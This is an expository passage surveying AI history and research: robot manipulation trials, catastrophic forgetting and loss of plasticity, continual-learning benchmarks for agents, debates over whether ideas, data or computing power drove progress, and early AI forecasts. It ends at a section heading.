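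Physical Intelligence, the American company that developed π0.7, builds models that generate movements from random numbers. Suppose a person moved a joint by 0.5 in a recording, and the random starting number is −0.7. During training, the model learns to predict the difference, 1.2. To produce a movement, it can add a tenth of the predicted difference ten times, which takes −0.7 to 0.5. It does this for all the joints at once, over a short stretch of movement.

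The random start helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the people in the recordings reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to give a single answer might average the two and hit the cup. A model that starts from random numbers can produce one path or the other.

### Tests in homes and at work

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports tests on everyday tasks that an outside roboticist had proposed, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. The company collected less than nine hours of extra data for most tasks. Its robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. A model that had the same extra training but not the earlier training on robot data never succeeded.

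Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model needs less preparation. The paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no folding data.

The strongest test in unfamiliar homes came from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 it published results from 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model that had not trained on Figure's large collection of human behaviour data.

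The scoring was strict. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, by the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent (腾讯科技), reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and that any safety intervention counted as a failure. But Figure ran the test itself, and its robots had practised the same three chores elsewhere with other objects. At a success rate of 56 per cent per chore, a robot would complete three in a row only about 18 per cent of the time.

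Workplaces are easier because the robot repeats the same task in the same place. In February 2026 a customer that uses Physical Intelligence's models for jobs such as packing orders reported that each new model was more reliable than the last. The customer still had a remote team to step in when the robots needed help.

Robots also struggle to combine reasoning with movement. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested robot systems on 30 simulated tasks in *Mind2Act World*. The best system succeeded in 52.7 per cent of attempts at tasks that mainly needed memory and reasoning, and 39.0 per cent at tasks that mainly needed precise movement. It succeeded in only 12.0 per cent of attempts at tasks that combined the two, in which each step depended on the physical result of the one before. The combined tasks were also longer, which probably explains part of the drop.

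### LeCun's house cat

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company working on the problem, was still arguing in 2026 that no robot matches a house cat. A cat can look at a shelf it has never seen and plan a jump to it by way of a chair. LeCun attributes this to the cat's *world model*, which lets it predict the results of its actions. He argues that a language model can't learn a good world model from text, because text contains too little information about the physical world.

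LeCun supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through sight. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

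LeCun is right about the robots of 2026. A cat can get around an unfamiliar house without help, while the best robots failed almost half the time at chores they had practised. But current methods could still catch up. Robot models no longer learn from text alone, and Figure increased its success rate sixfold by adding data about human behaviour, without changing the network design. Waymo's system needed far more than 20 hours of driving, but it now has fewer crashes than people do. More data of the right kind may make up for slow learning, at least where a company can afford to collect it.

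### Was Moravec right?

Moravec's comparison with a one-year-old is partly out of date, because computers can now recognise objects in photographs and robots can walk over rough ground. He also made reasoning sound easier than it was. Programs could play checkers in 1988, but they could not solve unfamiliar mathematical problems until decades later. His paradox still applies fairly well to skilled use of the hands.

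Nobody seems to have measured whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse, as Moravec's paradox claims. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the pattern comes from the tasks researchers choose to discuss. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will always seem to confirm the paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used the paradox to help rate 19,000 job tasks but did not test it against what AI systems can do.

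*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compares how hard people expected each task to be with how well five AI models did. The models found 76 per cent of the tasks rated hard for people difficult, compared with 44 per cent of those rated easy. This contradicts the paradox as a general rule, but it is only a partial test because the benchmark does not include any physical work.

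The evolutionary explanation does not fit the order of events well. Sight is far older than language, so it should have been harder to reproduce, but networks were recognising objects well in 2012, eight years before GPT-3. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, improves on the explanation by arguing that a skill's age matters only if being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce, and that plentiful training data can make up for evolution's head start. He predicted that AI would take over much of mathematics and programming before plumbing or surgery. This looks right so far, but an explanation based on data alone would have predicted the same.

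### Why sight came first

Scarce data is the best-supported explanation. When researchers built ImageNet, the web was already full of photographs that people could label cheaply. But as Physical Intelligence points out, nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because people can do it but can't put it into words. Figure and Physical Intelligence both found that models with broad training on physical behaviour did far better than models without it, even when both had the same data for the task itself.

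Training data for robots is scarce partly because their mistakes can do damage. An image classifier can make a million mistakes in training without harming anyone, whereas a robot can break a plate or its own hand. Self-driving cars were an intermediate case because, although their mistakes can kill people, companies could collect millions of miles of data with a person ready to take over.

Robot hardware was good enough for some housework long before any program could do the job. In 2008 a Stanford robot called PR1 tidied a living room while a person controlled it remotely. But hardware still limits finer work. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. Many robots also have little or no sense of touch, and even people have trouble lighting a match when their fingertips are numb.

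## Learning after training has ended, 1989 to 2026

Robot models and language models usually don't get better at a job by doing it, as a person folding laundry does, because their weights stay fixed once their developers release them. Developers freeze the weights partly because a network can lose what it learned earlier when it learns something new. Ashby's homeostat had a similar fault in 1956. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how bad the problem could be in networks trained by backpropagation.

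### The network that forgot its sums

McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 that involve adding 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's accuracy on the first set fell to 20 per cent within five rounds of training on the second, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero after fifteen. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

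People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but gradually. Rats may forget more abruptly, as networks do. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if the earlier learning had disappeared. Rats that learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

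### One weight, two tasks

A small example shows the cause. A unit outputs the weighted sum of two inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the output should be 1. In task B, both inputs are 1, and the output should be 0.

Training on task A raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. The output for task B is then 1, which is too high, so training on task B lowers both weights equally until w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is −0.5. The unit now gets task B right, but its output for task A has dropped to 0.5.

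Training on task A raises w₁, and training on task B lowers it. Weights of 1 and −1 would satisfy both tasks, but task B's examples don't show that task A depends on w₁ and not on w₂. French traces forgetting to this sharing of weights, which also helps a network apply what it has learned to new examples. Some early remedies made different examples use different hidden units, which reduced forgetting but also made the networks generalise less well.

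### Replaying old examples

The simplest remedy is to keep training on old examples along with the new ones. In the small example, returning to task A raises w₁ from 0.5 to 1, and task B then lowers both weights by 0.25, to 0.75 and −0.75. After another round they are 0.875 and −0.875, and further rounds bring them closer to 1 and −1.

Replaying old examples works well, but they have to be stored. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks. With full replay, a network learning its hundredth task must also retrain on the examples from the previous 99. Replaying only a sample takes less computation but protects the old tasks less reliably.

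### Protecting the important weights

Kirkpatrick's team at DeepMind wanted to protect old tasks without replaying them. Their method, *elastic weight consolidation*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. While the network learns task B, training minimises:

error on task B + the sum over all weights of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

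Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is an estimate of the weight's importance, roughly how sharply the error on task A would rise if the weight moved. Each penalty acts like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffest for the weights that matter most to task A.

In the small example, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because the second input is always 0 in task A. If λ is 1 and the error is half the squared difference from the right output, the results are:

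| Training on task B | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same penalty on both weights | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. Without a penalty, the network forgot earlier tasks. With an equal penalty on every weight, it remembered more but could not learn the new task properly. Elastic weight consolidation let it learn a series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

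They also had a network learn ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. Without the penalty, the network forgot each game while learning the next, and its total never reached 1 point. With the penalty, it learned to play several. The network also had a few weights reserved for each game and a component that recognised which game it was playing, so the penalty alone did not account for the result.

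Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the DeepMind paper under the same title and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. This loss of efficiency is likely to grow, because each task restricts more weights and a network of fixed size will eventually have few left that can change freely.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using a long series of tasks made from ImageNet. In each task, they trained a network on 1,200 small pictures to distinguish two kinds of object, tested it on 200 other pictures, and then moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder on average. The team never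 retested old pairs, so forgetting could not directly lower the score.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that the network got 89 per cent right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

The loss was more severe in a simulated, ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

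Dohare's team looked for the causes of this loss of learning ability in a series of 800 digit-recognition tasks. By the end, up to a quarter of the network's rectified units were stuck at an output of 0 and had stopped learning. The remaining weights had grown, and many units had become redundant. Some standard techniques, including dropout and a form of normalisation, made the loss of learning ability worse.

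The team's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few of the least useful units during training. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 adds 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3 to this average. The method gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so that the new unit does not affect the others at first. It also protects new units for a while, because they start with a score of 0 and would otherwise be replaced right away. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

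This was enough to prevent the decline on the ImageNet tasks. In another test, a residual network learned 100 categories of photograph, five at a time. With ordinary training, its final accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100, but continual backpropagation closed this gap.

Dohare and colleagues concluded that only methods that keep adding randomness preserve plasticity indefinitely. Their results are less clear-cut, because a simple penalty on large weights also worked on the ImageNet tasks, though only partly on the digits. They used fairly small networks, since a similar study of large language models would have cost far too much. In the photograph experiment, they kept training on the old categories, so that experiment is not evidence that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting.

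### Working around frozen weights

Developers of language models mostly avoid both problems by freezing the weights and supplying new information in other ways. One way is to put it in the *context*, the text a model reads before it replies. GPT-3 learned new tasks from examples in its context, and GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 from a record of its own moves and reasoning.

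However, a context has a limited length, and filling it can make a model perform worse. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 40 programming problems in one session. The system summarised older material when the session's record approached 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did about as well as when they started each problem afresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did about 6 percentage points worse.

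When the team raised the limit to a million tokens, all three models fell below their fresh-start scores, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus and 15.1 for DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. Summarising has a drawback too, because it discards details. After each summary, the agents had to do more work on the next two problems.

An agent can also save notes and small programs for later tasks. One agent in the *No Reset* experiments wrote a program that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it without checking whether there were more. Agents succeeded in 77.2 per cent of runs that used programs with a fixed limit, compared with 86.7 per cent of runs that used programs that checked they had everything. The agents chose which kind to write, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

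Notes generally help, but more elaborate memory does not always help more. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models and found that every kind of memory beat having none, but adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Notes from one kind of task can also be wrong for another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), Cheng, Du and colleagues raised an agent's average score on code repairs from 0.713 to 0.816 by showing it only notes from similar tasks.

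Notes, like expert systems, can hold only what someone can put into words. A network learns to recognise a dog through a vast number of small weight changes, which no written note could replace.

For that kind of learning, developers have to retrain. According to Dohare and colleagues, the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on everything, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Developers can also make smaller updates. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed describes how the coding company Cursor pools data from many users and updates its code-completion model in batches. Pooling reduces the harm a single example could do, but it can't teach the model one user's habits.

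### Testing whether agents improve

An agent that does well on a long series of tasks may simply have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once without:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, on a scale that ends at 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent.

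The benchmark covers six fields, from forecasting disease outbreaks to poker. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so remembering how the data is organised helps. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

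The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a full record of its earlier work, had a gain of 25.4 per cent. Results with GPT-5.4 show how much the type of memory matters:

| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE, which updates a set of lessons after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
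| The model's own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The full record's gain had a margin of error of about 9 points, so these figures are better evidence that special memory systems didn't help than that they did harm. A common failure was holding on to an early mistake despite feedback. But a gain of 100 per cent is probably impossible on some tests, because even a perfect learner needs time to learn how an unfamiliar database works.

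Results also depend on the choice of tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions. The ordinary series barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. In those series, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench* uses linked tasks of increasing difficulty. Working through them in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely between models.

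*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5 running in its Claude Code software, cleared 47.7 per cent of levels and finished 23.3 per cent of tasks. These low scores are weak evidence of whether the system learned during the tasks, because a system that learned nothing but had a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each level would clear about 46 per cent of levels and finish 24 per cent of tasks.

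### Whether the weights have to change

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning and co-wrote the plasticity paper, considers frozen weights a fundamental defect. He and Javed, his former student, founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia interview, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. No training can prepare a system for all of it, so the system has to keep adapting to the part it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet.

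Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the network would learn along with the weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. In the small example above, a step size of 0 for w₁ would keep it at 1 and leave w₂ to fall to −1. Continual backpropagation would supply fresh units. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model this way from the start, because the step sizes take time to learn. The two founders were talking to a venture capital firm and gave no results from a large language model. Sutton hopes to have the method working in the next couple of years.

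Sonya Huang of Sequoia put to them the opposing view that weights can hold the skills everyone needs while the context holds what is specific to each user. Results from Froger and colleagues give this view some support. They used the same data to train one copy of a model on separate tasks and another on tasks within long sessions. On programming problems unlike any in that training, working in a single long session lowered the first copy's score by 21.9 points and the second's by only 6.0. Before developers freeze a model's weights, they can therefore train it to make good use of a long record.

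Context and notes will probably be enough for much office work and programming, where most of what an agent needs to remember is already text. Sutton and Javed's case is stronger for physical skills and for anything else that is hard to describe and varies between users or places. Retraining on pooled data is a poor substitute there. *Continual Learning Bench* can't yet settle the argument because Asawa and colleagues tested no systems that update their weights, though they have invited other researchers to add some.

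## Whether ideas, data or computing power removed the obstacles

Sutton's case for agents that never stop learning is part of a wider view of AI's history, in which general methods succeed once computers are fast enough to run them. A first test of this view is to compare dates. If computing power was what researchers lacked, the ideas that eventually worked should have been proposed years before they succeeded.

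### How long the ideas waited

People can disagree about which idea was decisive, so for each obstacle the table lists an early and a late candidate and the number of years from each to success.

| Obstacle | Named | Candidates for the decisive idea | Success | Delay in years | Missing in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the best chess players | 1950 | Minimax with an evaluation function (1950) or full search in deepening rounds (1973) | 1997 | 47 or 24 | Speed, and thousands of hand-written patterns |
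| Training a hidden layer | 1961 | Backpropagation as a general procedure (1970) or for networks (1974) | 1986 | 16 or 12 | Experiments showing that it was useful |
| Training dozens of layers | 1991 | Memory cells that add (1997) or better starting weights (2010) | 2015 | 18 or 5 | Batch normalisation and residual connections |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 1966 | The neocognitron (1980) or convolution with backpropagation (1989) | 2012 | 32 or 23 | Labelled photographs and graphics processors |
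| Beating the best Go players | 1965 | Learning from self-play (1959) or Monte Carlo tree search (2006) | 2016 | 57 or 10 | Deep networks and processors to train them |
| Translating well | 1960 | Using the surrounding words (1949) or attention (2014) | 2016 | 67 or 2 | Electronic text and computing power |
| Reasoning in steps | 1988 | Reinforcing whole attempts (1992) or writing out steps (2022) | 2024 | 32 or 2 | Large language models |

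In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a program could play Go reasonably well only if somebody formalised the principles of good strategy or designed a program that learned. In 1992 Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 paper on backpropagation, published the basic rule behind DeepSeek's training method. The rule makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them.

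The delays alone can't settle whether ideas, data or computing power removed the obstacles, because their length depends on which idea is considered decisive. The median delay is 32 years with the early candidates but only 10 with the late ones. In translation, someone who chooses Weaver's 1949 proposal will conclude that a lack of data and computers held it back for 67 years, while someone who chooses attention will conclude that researchers had nearly everything except the idea.

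The early ideas in chess and vision, as first published, would have come close to working with the computers and data of the years in which they succeeded. A plain search at Deep Blue's speed would probably have played chess at grandmaster level, and AlexNet was in most respects a much larger version of the 1989 network.

Go and translation also needed new ideas. AlphaGo's policy network could beat a good tree-search program without searching at all, so faster computers alone would not have been enough for the 2006 method. No amount of text would have let IBM's translation system connect "box" with "pen". Training a hidden layer required neither more data nor more computing power. A computer of 1970 could easily have trained a small network to compute exclusive-or, but the people who knew the method had not shown what it could do.

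### Raw power and the bitter lesson

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI was making disappointing progress mainly because its computers were about a million times too weak. He estimated that human sight performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. Stanford's PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to perform one of these, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec compared AI to early aviation, in which designers with weak engines had to get the aerodynamics right first, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." He also believed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

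*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned reply among McCarthy's computer files and probably by him, called this last claim "simply false". It pointed out that, by Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he had a brute-force solution to vision, he could have demonstrated it on a single picture.

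This is a good argument that Moravec had no such solution in 1976, but it leaves out learning. At 44 hours per picture, one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take about 6,000 years. Finding the weights for a vision system took far more computing power than using them afterwards.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) turns the point about computing power into a general rule. He argues that researchers work as if the available computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like the only way to improve a system. Doing so helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and somebody gets better results with search or learning on a much bigger computer. His examples are chess, Go, vision and speech recognition. In a DARPA-sponsored speech competition in the 1970s, he writes, statistical methods beat programs that used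 knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

Go best supports the lesson that programs can improve by relying less on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and became stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo, and AlphaZero also made no use of the board's symmetry. Chess supports the lesson less clearly, because Deep Blue's hand-made patterns probably contributed to its victory.

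Six days later, Rodney Brooks, who had built robots without central plans, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019), where he argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Convolution builds in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also design the rest of the network and special chips for it, and they assemble and label the training set. Where they leave knowledge out, the network can fail. Brooks mentions one that read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a person would know from the red that it was a stop sign.

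In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer to classify images without most of the structure that convolution builds in. Trained only on ImageNet, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after training on about 300 million images it did better. As Sutton would expect, the built-in knowledge was valuable when data was scarce but became unnecessary with enough of it. People still had to design the transformer and collect the images, though, so Brooks was right that the work had moved to those tasks.

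He was wrong to expect Sutton's approach to become impractical as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, slowed. Developers kept increasing computing power by buying more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

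### The hardware lottery

Extra computing power helps only methods that can use it. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, other researchers used nearly the same method to train a network of similar size on a few machines with graphics processors, which existed because people wanted better video games.

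Hooker suggests that hardware may have held back the capsule network, a design that tracks how the parts of an object fit together. It runs slowly on chips built for ordinary networks, so researchers can't easily test how well a large one would work.

Transformers also benefit from suitable hardware, since graphics processors can do all their comparisons at once, but they seem to be a better method than LSTM networks even without that advantage. Gundlach and colleagues removed it by counting arithmetic operations instead of time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as many to reach a higher one. The comparison may still be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published very little on large LSTMs, a kind of neglect Hooker would expect.

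### Limits that act together

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar look for combinations of causes. A system may be unable to represent the right answer, to find it with the computing power available, or to learn it reliably from the available data. They call a method fragile if at least two of these limits apply.

Computer vision before 2012 was limited by both data and computing power. Learned features had no advantage over hand-designed ones while labelled photographs were scarce, and a 1998 processor would have been too slow to make much use of a million images. A researcher who removed only one of these limits would have seen little improvement and might reasonably have given up.

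The account is less useful for predicting when a method will fail. Any one of the limits can be enough to stop a method, so requiring two is a matter of definition. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a limit is real. The two researchers roughly calculate from classical theory that a network needs about 3,200 labelled examples per weight, or 32 million for a network with 10,000 weights. By the same rule, AlexNet, with 60 million weights, would have needed 192 billion images, but it had 1.2 million. They acknowledge that such theory explains little about large networks, and they don't claim that the limits caused the AI winters.

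### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early attempt to compare ideas and hardware. It covered logical satisfiability, the games of chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, mathematical optimisation and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, although the data was often noisy.

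For neural networks, the usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*:

gain = computing the old method needs / computing the new method needs for the same result

By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the computation that AlexNet had needed in 2012. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 per year on average.

Researchers often can't rerun the old method at the scale of the newest models, so they calculate the gain from better algorithms as the improvement that added computing power doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate productivity. Suppose a new model does as well as the old method would with 600 times the original computing power, but its developers used only 100 times as much. Researchers would credit the remaining factor of six to algorithms, though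 it also includes the effect of anything else the calculation leaves out, such as better training data.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used published results to estimate a gain from better algorithms of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and another group of colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year.

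Gundlach's team investigated the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, and generous allowances for changes the team had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold.

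The missing gains appeared when the team trained networks of different sizes. The transformer's lead over LSTM grew with the amount of computing. The team extended its results to about 10^22 operations, its figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers gives a gain of 352 times, Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data gives 3.7 times, and the remaining improvements give 2.6 times. These multiply to roughly 3,400 times.

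The earlier study by Ho and colleagues found that changes of this kind were negligible. But it relied on models from different years, and better methods had arrived together with more computing, so their effects were hard to separate. Gundlach's experiments could separate them, but the largest network tested had 29 million weights, and the factor of 352 comes from extending a trend very far. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, but the exact figure is uncertain.

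If this is right, researchers cannot simply add up the separate contributions of ideas and computing power. A small laboratory in 2017 would have gained much less from the transformer than Google did. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63 per cent a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays twice as high throughout.

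Some of the credit given to algorithms may belong to data. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. Patel and Han compared model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, and their results also favour data. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach's team found.

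Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of how well its models predict text. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

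Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 predicted text almost equally well, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability rose from 130 to 140.5. Better text prediction can't explain that rise, but reinforcement learning, which also uses computing power, probably can. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company that tests thousands of ideas to find a few good algorithms uses computing power that isn't counted in the size of its final training run.

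### Obstacles and ideas missing from the table

The table's choice of cases favours computing power because it leaves out advances that did not have to wait for faster computers or more data. Reiter solved the formal frame problem with better axioms, and Pearl found a consistent way to combine uncertain evidence. The table also leaves out unsolved obstacles, so its delays probably understate how long a typical obstacle lasts. For example, researchers identified catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and still have not solved it 37 years later.

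Ideas that never worked are a bigger omission. Backpropagation and convolution succeeded only after decades, but they are little guide to the chances of an idea that researchers neglect today, because nobody seems to have counted the ideas that failed after just as long. Generality and faster computers were not always enough. Resolution was a general method that relied on search, one of the two kinds of method that Sutton recommends, but it had only rare successes over thirty years in which computers got faster.

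## How well experts predicted which obstacles would last

Researchers rarely record the ideas they give up on, but they have published predictions about AI since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed.

### The early optimists

Simon and Newell (1958) predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered beautiful. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs. Simon had presented these predictions at a banquet in November 1957.

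The chess prediction took forty years to come true. The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture after 39 years, although people had supplied the statement to prove. Psychologists never came to write their theories mainly as programs, and the music prediction is too vague to score. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed. Their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

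Muehlhauser (2016) read many of these early forecasts in context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and found that people often exaggerate them. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But he also expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work and in services that require meeting customers. His date was far too early, but robots are still behind people in rough manual work.

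In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Even if a generation means thirty years, that period ended in 1997, when no program could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. The statistician I. J. Good kept revising his estimate of when a machine would be able to design better machines. In 1959 he guessed it would take about 20 years, but by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, some 15 years later than his 1959 guess.

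The most extreme forecast, attributed to Minsky, may have been invented and is poor evidence of what he believed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described Shakey doing things it could not do. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the reporter never saw a demonstration.

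A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Forecast | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| After more than 50 years | 42% |

The fifty years ended in 2022, so the most cautious group was right by most definitions. It was also the largest group, but more than half of the respondents chose a date that was too early.

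Collections of published forecasts are less reliable than surveys, partly because people with no strong view rarely publish a date. In one collection of 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews. One person's views can also be hard to classify. Muehlhauser counts Claude Shannon among the moderate sceptics of the early 1960s, but Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes him as confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

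### What Dreyfus got right

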